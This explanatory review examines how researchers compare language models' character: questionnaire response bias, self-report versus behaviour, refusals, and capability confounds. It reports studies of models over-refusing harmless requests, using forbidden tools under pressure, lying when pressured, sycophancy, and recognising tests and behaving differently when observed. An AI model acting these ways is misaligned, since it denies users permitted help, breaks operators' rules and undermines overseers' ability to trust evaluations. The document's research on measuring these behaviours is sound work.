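A questionnaire is one of the easiest ways to compare two models' characters, because it needs only a few hundred short answers and no access to the models' activations. Researchers show a model statements such as "I worry about things", ask it to rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes it, and average the ratings into scores. Most use inventories that psychologists wrote for people, usually to measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood).

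In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue that the differences between models on personality questionnaires come mostly from how the models use the answer scale. They gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 instruct models (46 open, 10 proprietary) and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people.

### Two statements worded in opposite directions

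A response bias is a tendency to favour one end of a scale, or one of the labelled options, whatever the question is about. Some people, for example, agree with almost everything. To detect this, psychologists word some statements the opposite way round. Agreeing with "I worry about things" raises a neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. Someone who agrees out of habit will agree with both, whereas an anxious person will agree only with the first.

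Meyer and colleagues put this into a formula. Let θ be the respondent's level of the trait and b the response bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, the expected answers are

F = θ + b, for statements that raise the score (forward items)

R = (6 − θ) + b, for statements that lower it (reverse items)

Solving for the two unknowns gives

θ = 3 + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − 3

The table applies this to three invented respondents.

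| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait (θ) | Bias (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Model P | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Model Q | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Models P and Q have the same level of anxiety. But a questionnaire made up only of forward items would score P at 4 and Q at 2, making P look more anxious. With only reverse items, flipped so that a high score still means more anxiety, P would score 2 and Q would score 4. The choice of items alone would determine which model looked more anxious.

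Most inventories contain both kinds of item, so some of the bias cancels out:

score = θ + (share of forward items − share of reverse items) × b

In the inventory that Meyer and colleagues used, 33 of the 60 neuroticism items are forward and 27 are reverse. A bias of one point therefore moves the score by only 0.1, whereas it would move the score by the full point on a scale with no reverse items.

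### What the split shows in 56 models

F and R tend to be negatively correlated when respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated when they differ mainly in response bias. Meyer and colleagues therefore use the correlation, ρ, to calculate the share due to bias as (1 + ρ) / 2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which gives bias shares of 9 and 84 per cent. Across all five traits, the share was 9 to 16 per cent in people and 81 to 90 per cent in models.

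These percentages describe how the models' answers vary. The effect on a final score depends on the balance between regular and reverse-scored items. This inventory is nearly balanced, so most of the bias cancels out, and the models' trait estimates differ rather little and fall close to the midpoint of the scale. The bias distorts scores far more in questionnaires with few or no reverse-scored items, which Meyer and colleagues note is true of many widely used ones.

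Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every statement. Leaving them out lowers the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, but bias still dominates. Sycophancy doesn't explain the pattern either, because some models lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Each model's bias was fairly stable within one type of instrument, so giving two models the same questionnaire again would probably reproduce the same false difference.

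That stability also makes a standard check misleading. Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by whether the answers to its items go together, assuming that a shared trait connects them, but a response bias can connect them just as well. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 instruments, 24 of them about risk-taking, and found that the models' answers were less consistent in instruments with more reverse items (a correlation of −0.95, against −0.41 in people). With almost no reverse items, Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, reached 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as good evidence of a coherent trait. In balanced instruments, consistency fell to about zero.

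Tasks that ask for a choice instead of a rating have the same weakness. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model with a habit of picking B will look adventurous.

Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, with about the same bias as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and roughly double on openness and extraversion. But only ten proprietary models were tested, so the evidence on the most capable models is much thinner than on small open ones.

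### The same questions in a different order

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), measured how much a model's answers change when nothing important about the questions has changed. Their PERSIST framework uses a 44-item Big Five inventory and a 27-item questionnaire about narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. They put the questions in 250 random orders and kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation, so what came before each question varied with the order. They set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 points.

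A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. A Big Five score averages about nine such answers, which reduces the variation unless one order shifts them all in the same direction. So in the largest models, which varied less than smaller ones, reordering probably can't explain a gap of a whole point between two profiles, but it could easily explain a gap of a tenth of a point.

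Tosato and colleagues also prepared 100 paraphrases of each question. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, rewording made answers vary more than reordering alone did. In the 19 smaller models, it made no significant difference. Replacing human experiences with things a chatbot might do, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", did not reduce the variation. Having models reason before they answered mostly increased it.

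A researcher can reduce this kind of error by averaging over many orders and wordings. Averaging doesn't reduce response bias, which pushes the answers the same way every time, so a profile also needs balanced items.

### Whether models act as they describe themselves

Balanced items have a limit too, because socially desirable answers still show up as trait rather than bias, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose training has taught a model to describe itself as calm. It will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", and the formula will score this as low neuroticism. Checking whether the description is true requires observing how the model behaves.

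Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared the self-descriptions of 12 instruct models with their behaviour in tasks from psychology. In one task, the model is told that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, then decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers record whether it changes its answer. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

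About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent, so the self-descriptions may not be wholly unrelated to behaviour. But only 52 per cent of the significant links ran in the direction that research on people would predict, against 50 per cent expected by chance, so the name of a trait was little help in predicting behaviour. Some of the larger models did better. For Qwen3 235B, 82 per cent of links ran in the predicted direction, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the last two figures were too uncertain to rule out chance.

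Han and colleagues then instructed the models to be agreeable. The models described themselves as much more agreeable, but gave way to users' opinions little or no more often than before. The team also compared six base models with their instruct versions, and the instruct versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Because such answers predict behaviour only weakly, much of what a questionnaire-based diff would count as a change in character from post-training may only be a change in how the models describe themselves.

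One possible excuse is that the Big Five describe people and miss the ways chatbots differ. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this with 300 new items about chatbot behavior, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three LLM judges rated every reply, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

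The new items formed five consistent scales, but the models' scores correlated only 0.09 on average with the human ratings. Human raters were more consistent about guardedness, meaning how cautious a model is and how readily it refuses, than about any other trait, yet their ratings correlated −0.14 with the models' own descriptions. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while the raters rated it much more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but even that figure is uncertain with so few models, and self-described verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

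Contreras also found that a questionnaire can look better than it is when it is checked only against LLM judges. On responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Controlling for length and formatting did not remove the correlation with the LLM judges' ratings. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant in a single test (p = 0.04), so the finding needs repeating.

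### The case for questionnaires

Questionnaires are cheap and standardised, and they allow direct comparison with large samples of people. Meyer and colleagues cite work by Serapio-García and colleagues, which found that language models' personality scores were reliable and valid, and that the text the models went on to write reflected those scores. Meyer and colleagues reply that the reliability figures now need to be rechecked for the balance of items.

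Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), some of whom also described the personality illusion, offer a better defence in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They point out that broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so they tried questions about the intended behaviour itself. Instead of a Big Five item such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", they used, for example, "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

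In 11 models, answers to these narrower questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour in tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about as high as in people. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under the same conditions, so the earlier failure was partly due to the questions used.

However, these models answered the questions and did the task in one conversation, so their answers about themselves could lead them to behave consistently in the task. When Kocielnik and colleagues used separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy and remained only for honesty and implicit bias. For implicit bias, the stronger a model's stated intention to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its answers were. The question therefore does predict behaviour, but in the opposite direction from what the answer suggests.

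The correlations also come from comparing each model with itself under different settings, such as other temperatures or system prompts. A model may act more carefully in settings where its answers predict careful behavior, yet still act less carefully than another model whose answers don't. Contreras compared models with one another, as a diff requires, and found almost no link. Narrow questions may therefore be useful for monitoring one model on one task, but little evidence shows that they can rank two models by character.

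### When a model does not answer

Researchers who use questionnaires often avoid missing answers by forcing the model to reply. Meyer and colleagues restricted the open models' output to valid ratings, so those models could not refuse a question such as whether they like parties. In open-ended tests a model can refuse, and many researchers drop the refusals and compare the remaining answers. Dropping refusals is safe only if they are unrelated to the behaviour under study.

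Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran into this problem when repeating classic psychology experiments on language models. In the minimal-group experiment, people belong to a group for a trivial reason, such as preferring Klee's paintings to Kandinsky's, and still tend to give their own group more points. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes refused to divide points between groups at all. How often it refused depended on whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the groups were familiar or invented, and whether the system prompt began with a sentence describing the model as agreeable or as disagreeable:

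| Groups | Experiment named? | No description | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | No | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Klee and Kandinsky | Yes | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented, by coin toss | No | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented, by coin toss | Yes | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Either description made the model much more willing to take part. Bose had planned to compare favouritism between these conditions, but refusals had filtered the answers differently in each one. In the Klee and Kandinsky version with the experiment named, the model gave its own group an advantage of over 21 per cent of the points when it had no description, and about 8 per cent when the description was disagreeable. Some of that gap is probably real, because the advantage without a description would still have been at least 16 per cent if every refusal had been an even split. But we can't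 tell from the remaining answers how the model would have divided the points in the cases it refused.

Bose's software at first recorded the refusals as unreadable output because they contained curly apostrophes and the software searched for straight ones. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) also reports missing answers that vary by model and condition. In one of its experiments, six models had high rates of missing answers in the control condition, the baseline for measuring any effect.

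### What makes models refuse harmless requests

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, varied several possible causes of refusal at once. They gave 16 open models three harmless tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. The persona prompts used nine wordings to ask how each of 15 kinds of person, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, would classify the text.

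The choice of model had the largest effect on refusals, followed by the task, the kind of person the prompt was about and the wording. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5 32B never refused. The average refusal rate over all models was 14.7 per cent for the offensiveness task and 1.4 per cent for the logic task. Across the politeness and offensiveness tasks, models refused 14.7 per cent of prompts about a Black person and 4.3 per cent of those about a man.

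Wording had the smallest effect on average, but for some models nearly all refusals depended on it. A third of the prompts left the form of the answer open, and the rest told the model to give only a label. On offensiveness, Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7 per cent of the open prompts and 13.2 per cent of all prompts, so almost all of its refusals came from the open ones, as did those of Qwen1.5 32B. Either model could look much more cautious than another model, or no different, depending on whether the prompt ended with "Only answer with the label".

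The exact refusal rates are less certain than the pattern. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted any reply that began with certain phrases as a refusal, and did not have people check the results. One of the phrases was "no,", which could also begin a real answer. The models are also fairly small and now old, and the newer Llama and Qwen models in the study refused much less than the earlier ones.

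### A worked example

In an invented example, a researcher gives two models the same 100 prompts, 60 mild and 40 contentious, to find out which model is blunter. Both models are blunt in 30 per cent of their answers to mild prompts and 70 per cent of their answers to contentious ones. Model A answers every prompt, but Model B refuses 30 of the contentious ones.

| | Blunt on mild prompts | Blunt on contentious prompts | Blunt overall |
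|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| Model B | 18 of 60 | 7 of 10 | 25 of 70 (36%) |

If the researcher drops the refusals, B looks ten points less blunt than A. The whole gap arises because 60 per cent of A's answers are to mild prompts, compared with 86 per cent of B's.

The simplest fix is to compare the models only on the 70 prompts that both answered. If the ten contentious prompts among these are typical, each model is blunt on 18 + 7 = 25 of the 70, so the gap is zero.

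That result covers only 70 prompts. For all 100, the researcher can work out the lowest and highest rates of bluntness that B could have had:

lowest = blunt answers / all prompts = 25 / 100 = 25%

highest = (blunt answers + refusals) / all prompts = (25 + 30) / 100 = 55%

The lowest estimate of B's bluntness assumes that it would have been tactful on every prompt it refused, and the highest assumes that it would have been blunt on all of them. A's 46 per cent lies between these bounds, so without a further assumption the researcher can't tell whether B would have been more or less blunt than A if it had answered every prompt. The gap between the bounds always equals the refusal rate, here 30 percentage points. For a model that refuses only 2 per cent of prompts, the gap is 2 points, which leaves little uncertainty.

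To get a single figure, the researcher might assume that B would have treated the 30 refused prompts like the ten contentious ones it answered. That adds 21 blunt answers and brings B to 46 per cent, level with A. The assumption fails if B refused the prompts that would have drawn its bluntest replies.

Missing answers can also be filled in with the most common answer. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, leaves refusals out of its main analysis, then checks the result by replacing each refusal with the most common answer to that question. This suits a test that asks each question many times and gets few refusals. It would suit the invented example poorly, because the result depends on which prompts supply the most common answer. The most common answer to B's contentious prompts is blunt, which would give 55 per cent, while the most common answer to all its prompts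 is tactful, which would give 25 per cent.

Comparing only the prompts that both models answered can also fail when a model answers a prompt on some attempts and refuses it on others. If B tends to refuse when its reply would have been blunt, its remaining replies will look tactful even on those prompts. The bounds still work if the researcher counts every attempt, not just every prompt.

Some researchers leave out whole models that often refuse to answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions in Smartvote, a Swiss guide that matches voters with candidates. This keeps the political scores cleaner but removes the models that refuse most from the comparison. Refusal rates also depended on the prompt. In the same study's German-language test on Swiss referendums, Gemini refused 98 per cent of the brief questions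 but 13 per cent of those with full context.

### Refusal as a result in its own right

Refusing can itself express caution. In the invented example, the two models are equally blunt when they answer, but B declines three-quarters of the contentious prompts and A declines none. A user would notice that difference long before any difference in tone. A researcher who reports only the score on shared prompts leaves it out, and one who counts refusals as tactful answers wrongly concludes that B is more tactful than A when it answers.

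Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found both problems in real data in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with a current or past mental health condition. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting the person a room, and another asked what someone should do in a practical situation. Only Llama 3.1 refused. It refused 58 of the 60 practical prompts about North Koreans and 33 of the 60 about Americans. The usual filter would have deleted these refusals before anyone measured bias.

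Putting the refusals back did not solve the problem. One tool looks for biased words, and it found almost none in a polite refusal. On the prompts about feelings, its bias score for answers about North Koreans was 2.16 times the score for Americans when refusals were excluded. Including them lowered the ratio to 1.95, which made the model seem to treat the group it refused more often more fairly. A list of hateful words appeared to detect the extra refusals, but only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list. LLM judges did no better at finding the pattern because they were given one answer at a time and could not compare refusal rates between groups.

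Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group next to the bias score of the completed answers. They also suggest a third category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer. A comparison of two models' characters could likewise report the refusal rate for each kind of prompt next to the trait scores on shared prompts.

A high refusal rate may come from a rule about one subject, so it doesn't establish a cautious character. Gemma, for example, had refusal latents that responded to particular kinds of request. Llama 3.1's refusals depended heavily on the nationality of the person in the prompt, which makes them hard to read as general caution.

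## Comparisons across model generations: when greater ability looks like better character

A newer model usually has more knowledge than the one it replaces, follows instructions more precisely and is better at detecting when it is being tested. Each of these improvements can change the model's score for honesty, modesty or caution even if its dispositions stay the same. This problem remains even when neither model refuses any questions.

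### Knowing more leaves less room for bluffing

In a hypothetical example, two models answer the same 200 questions. When either model doesn't know an answer, it makes up a false one half the time and admits its ignorance the other half.

| | Model A (older) | Model B (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer | 100 | 160 |
| Questions it can't answer | 100 | 40 |
| Made-up answers | 50 | 20 |
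| False answers, out of 200 | 25% | 10% |
| Bluffing when ignorant | 50% | 50% |

Anyone who counts false answers will find B much more honest. If k is the share of questions a model can answer and b is how often it bluffs on the rest, then

share of false answers = (1 − k) × b

The two models have the same b, so the whole gap comes from k. B would look more honest than A even if it bluffed on all 40 questions it can't answer, because only 20 per cent of its answers would be false.

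*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by using a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't pressured to say something else. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if it contradicts its belief under pressure. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is therefore wrong but not lying. Developers have not always made this distinction. The paper cites a 2023 Anthropic document that described its honesty tests as checking for accurate, factual information, and by that standard B is more honest than A.

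Losing ability can make a model look dangerous. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on several harmless tasks. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one Qwen model answered harmful requests mostly with single characters. Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, marked many of these answers as unsafe, even though a single character can't help anyone do harm.

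### Following instructions more exactly

Suppose an operator tells two customer-service chatbots to point out any doubt about their answers. The older one loses track of the instruction after a few messages and the newer one doesn't. In the transcripts the newer chatbot seems more modest, but without the instruction the two might express doubt equally often.

A short instruction can change a trait score substantially. When the MASK team used a system prompt to tell models to answer honestly and truthfully, the honesty score rose by 12.2 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and by 8.8 for Llama 2 13B. Such a test therefore partly measures how well a model follows the prompt. Following prompts well can also lower a capable model's score, because MASK's pressure prompts involve tasks such as writing press statements when the truth is inconvenient, and a model that carries out the request more faithfully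 may lie more.

Some tests give a model conflicting instructions. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives a model a task, a safe software tool and a harmful one that the system prompt forbids. The safe tool always returns an error, while up to 12 messages put increasing pressure on the model to finish. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool. When asked directly, the 12 models tested identified the tool as off limits more than 99 per cent of the time, but under pressure they used it in 46.9 per cent of scenarios on average.

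A newer model does not always follow the rules better. Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.7 per cent of scenarios and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 36.5 per cent. With pressure, the figures were 77.8 and 68.0 per cent. The newer model looks much less obedient without pressure and somewhat more obedient with it, so neither result alone would support a claim about its character.

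### Recognising a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, or worse if the scenario is so artificial that nothing seems to depend on the outcome.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models recognize tests by showing them 746 transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, but Haiku is also the smaller model. Google's two Pro models are a cleaner comparison, with 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

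Style also complicates this measurement. Every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat how often a model recognises tests when asked as an upper limit on how often it does so unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unprompted. Remarks in a model's written reasoning about being tested give a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They cite tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of runs designed to bring out scheming. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an OpenAI training run. Anthropic's system card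 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the developer's report on the model's tests and risks) gives a rise from 20 to 80 per cent over training. These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies' models.

The effect on behaviour is less clear. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 report that manipulating activations linked to test recognition changed safety-relevant behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites another Anthropic document about an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model too often remarked that it was being tested.

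*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites contrary evidence. Knecht and colleagues found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what the models did. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the compliance gap, the difference in how readily a model complies when it seems to be under observation and when it doesn't, and found a gap of more than 1 per cent in only five of 25 models. When a model often recognises tests, researchers therefore have reason to doubt a good score, but they can't tell from the recognition rate how many points to subtract. To find out, they have to change the signs of testing and see whether the behaviour changes.

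Scores of zero make it harder to tell whether newer models have better character or only greater ability. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 on a low setting and GPT-5.5 on two settings used no forbidden tools in any of ten PropensityBench conditions. The best of the earlier models, OpenAI's o3, had used them in 10.5 per cent of scenarios under pressure. Better dispositions could explain the zeros, but so could closer attention to the system prompt or recognition of a published benchmark. Two models that score zero may still differ in situations the test doesn't cover.

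### How closely trait scores follow ability

The best-known study of this relationship is from 2024. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined them into one capability score:

capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's standardised score on one benchmark. The weights w give the combination of scores on which the models differ most, and this combination captured 70.8 per cent of the variation. The team then calculated the rank correlation between this combined score and each safety benchmark, with a higher safety score always meaning safer behaviour.

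| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

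The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general ability more closely than two capability benchmarks typically tracked each other. *Safetywashing* suggests that tests of moral knowledge behave like ability tests and tests of tendencies don't, but it warns against relying on that distinction without measuring. Negative correlations can also mislead. A correlation of −0.67 means that the more capable models were more sycophantic, which could hide a real improvement in candour between two generations.

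The formula used to score a trait can affect whether a more able model appears to have better character. Calibration, for example, is close to what people mean by intellectual modesty: a well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. One study applied two common measures of calibration to the same knowledge test. The root-mean-square calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy directly, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score, which also reflects how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, had a correlation of 0.955. By the Brier score, a newer model could therefore look more modest just because it gets more answers right.

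Later studies don't agree on a direction. Across the 27 models tested in MASK, the computing power used in training correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60. Some of the negative correlation with honesty may come from the scoring, because MASK doesn't count a model as lying when it has no consistent belief, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose two models each lie in 40 per cent of the cases where they have a belief. If the smaller one has a belief in half of all cases and the larger one in 90 per cent, their overall rates of lying are 20 and 36 per cent, and the larger model looks less honest only because it has beliefs more often.

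*PropensityBench* reports a correlation of about 0.10 between 12 models' scores and their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, and concludes that ability and propensity are largely separate. In a figure caption, the paper interprets this correlation to mean that more capable models misbehave slightly more, but in the text it says they are slightly safer. With only 12 models, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.50 to 0.64, so the data can't rule out a substantial link in either direction. The design also doesn't entirely remove the effect of ability, because a model has to gather information before it can call the safe tool, while the forbidden one needs no input, so misbehaving is easier for a weak model.

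Other samples are just as small. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a measure of how well models judge their own performance correlated at 0.64 with a knowledge benchmark across eight models, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.93. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) links harmful behaviour after reinforcement learning to model size and capability in three environments, but in one of them, leaving out one model could reduce the correlation to about 0.1.

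A January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong has a larger sample but is a much weaker source. In it, Osterbur, an independent researcher, compared about 45 models under six conditions. Three language models rated the answers on nine qualities. He averaged depth and authenticity into "sophistication", and transgression, aggression, tribalism and grandiosity into "disinhibition". The correlations between the two ranged from 0.46 to 0.72, and sophistication had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on a hard science benchmark.

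That last figure suggests that sophistication tracks ability, but it doesn't confirm that sophistication is linked to disinhibition. The same judges rated all the qualities at once and without blinding, as Osterbur acknowledges, so a vivid, forceful answer could score higher on both. The differences were also tiny. In the ordinary condition, average disinhibition was 1.54 on a scale from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The post carries an automated rejection notice under the forum's rules on text written with language models, and nobody appears to have replicated the result.

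These correlations across released models don't establish that ability causes the change in trait scores, because newer models have usually also had different safety training.

### Remedies and their costs

Comparing only models trained from the same base removes most differences in what they learned during pre-training, but it also rules out most comparisons between generations, since a new generation often has a new base. Post-training can change ability too, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues' single-letter answers show. There may also be few suitable pairs. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, a safety score of 0.48 and V3.2, a related non-reasoning model, a score of 0.52, but cautions that one pair can't support a general conclusion. It also doesn't establish that the two were trained from identical weights.

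Researchers can also keep only the items that both models can do. This works for tests in which a model chooses between two actions, provided that both models can carry out either one. It doesn't work for tests of bluffing, because a model has no reason to bluff on a question it can answer. Those tests need questions that neither model can answer. In the invented example, if B can answer everything that A can, 40 such questions remain, and each model should bluff on about 20. With so few questions, the two bluffing rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance alone. Questions that neither model can answer are also likely to be unusually obscure.

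Conditioning on knowledge uses more of the data. The researcher first finds out what each model knows, then calculates its rate of bluffing or lying over only the relevant cases. MASK asks the model a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, adds two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. This makes the test longer and introduces errors. The automated pipeline agreed with the team's hand labels on 86.4 per cent of 150 examples. The two models' rates also come from different sets of questions, and one set may be more likely to elicit lies than the other.

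With many models, one can adjust statistically:

trait score = α + γ × capability + remainder

The researcher fits α and γ across all the models and compares the remainders. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), rankings of 15 models by different persuasion tests correlated with capability at anywhere from 0.90 to −0.57. The −0.57 came from a test that asks models to argue for a false claim, which more capable models refused to do more often. Removing the effect of capability lowered the average correlation between the eight reliable rankings from 0.252 to 0.152 and significantly changed 21 of the 28 pairwise correlations. Some of the apparent agreement about which models are persuasive was therefore due to capability.

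This method needs more than two models, because a straight line fits any two points exactly and leaves no remainder. It can also discard a real change, because if a company improves its models' honesty and ability at the same time, γ absorbs part of the improvement in honesty. Even when there is a remainder, the method doesn't identify its cause. Osterbur found that OpenAI's models were less disinhibited than their sophistication predicted and suggested deliberate restraint by the company as the reason, but any other difference between OpenAI's models and the rest could produce the same remainder.

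### Traits that require ability

A more basic objection is that some traits consist partly of ability. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for help with a birthday message to their mother and mention in passing that it will be the first since her funeral. The older model misses this and writes something cheerful, while the newer one notices that the mother has died and responds gently. A researcher who adjusts for reading comprehension may find no difference in tact, but the user would be right to say that the newer model was more tactful.

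It can help to split the trait in two:

tactful replies = share of cues noticed × share of gentle replies once noticed

If the older model notices 40 per cent of such cues, the newer one notices 80 per cent, and both respond gently nine times out of ten when they notice, their rates of tact are 36 and 72 per cent. The newer model is tactful twice as often, but it is no more inclined to be kind. *Safetywashing* draws a similar distinction between cognitive empathy (understanding another person's feelings) and compassionate empathy, which adds a wish to help. The paper lists this among the intuitive arguments it treats as unreliable without measurements.

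One test is to tell both models outright that the user's mother has died. If the older model then responds as gently as the newer one, the original difference was in noticing the death. But such tests rarely separate ability from character completely. A model that bluffs may have failed to detect that it lacked the answer, so even the 50 per cent in the bluffing example could partly reflect ability. And a model that has been told about the funeral still needs skill as well as goodwill to find words that are kind without being mawkish.

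## Controlled prompt sets and matched contexts

Ability and character are hard to separate once the models have answered. Researchers can make this easier by choosing prompts and context so that little besides the trait can differ. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 used designed prompts to compare models' characters, and each removed some confounds but not others.

### Requests that set two values against each other

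Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for differences between models where a developer's written guidelines give no clear answer. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request for which no answer could fully satisfy both values. In one, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50 per cent on IT costs. The team also made versions in which the user already leans towards one of the two values. The study used more than 300,000 of these requests.

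Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and a language model matched each real answer to a point on that range. The disagreement on a request is

D = the larger of SD(scores for value 1) and SD(scores for value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across the models. If D is at least 1.5, at least two models are three or more points apart. The models diverged strongly on more than 70,000 requests. On a varied selection of 43,960 of these, Claude 4 Opus then named the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others. Claude models stood out for ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models for efficiency, and Gemini and Grok for emotional depth.

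Length and layout can affect these labels because the method controls for neither. A short answer may look efficient, for example, and a long one emotionally deep. Refusals can affect the labels too. Claude models refused up to seven times as often as others, and a refusal that explains its reasons could count as showing ethical responsibility. Many of Claude 4 Opus's refusals on biology came from a separate filter that is part of Anthropic's product but not of the model's weights. The filter blocked even a request for a study plan in synthetic biology.

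In one of the study's examples, an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose. GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden, and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. Zhang and colleagues fault Grok for trying to influence the voter, and the willingness to pick a candidate could well be a trait. But the models may have named different candidates only because their training data ended at different times, since Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate in the summer of 2024.

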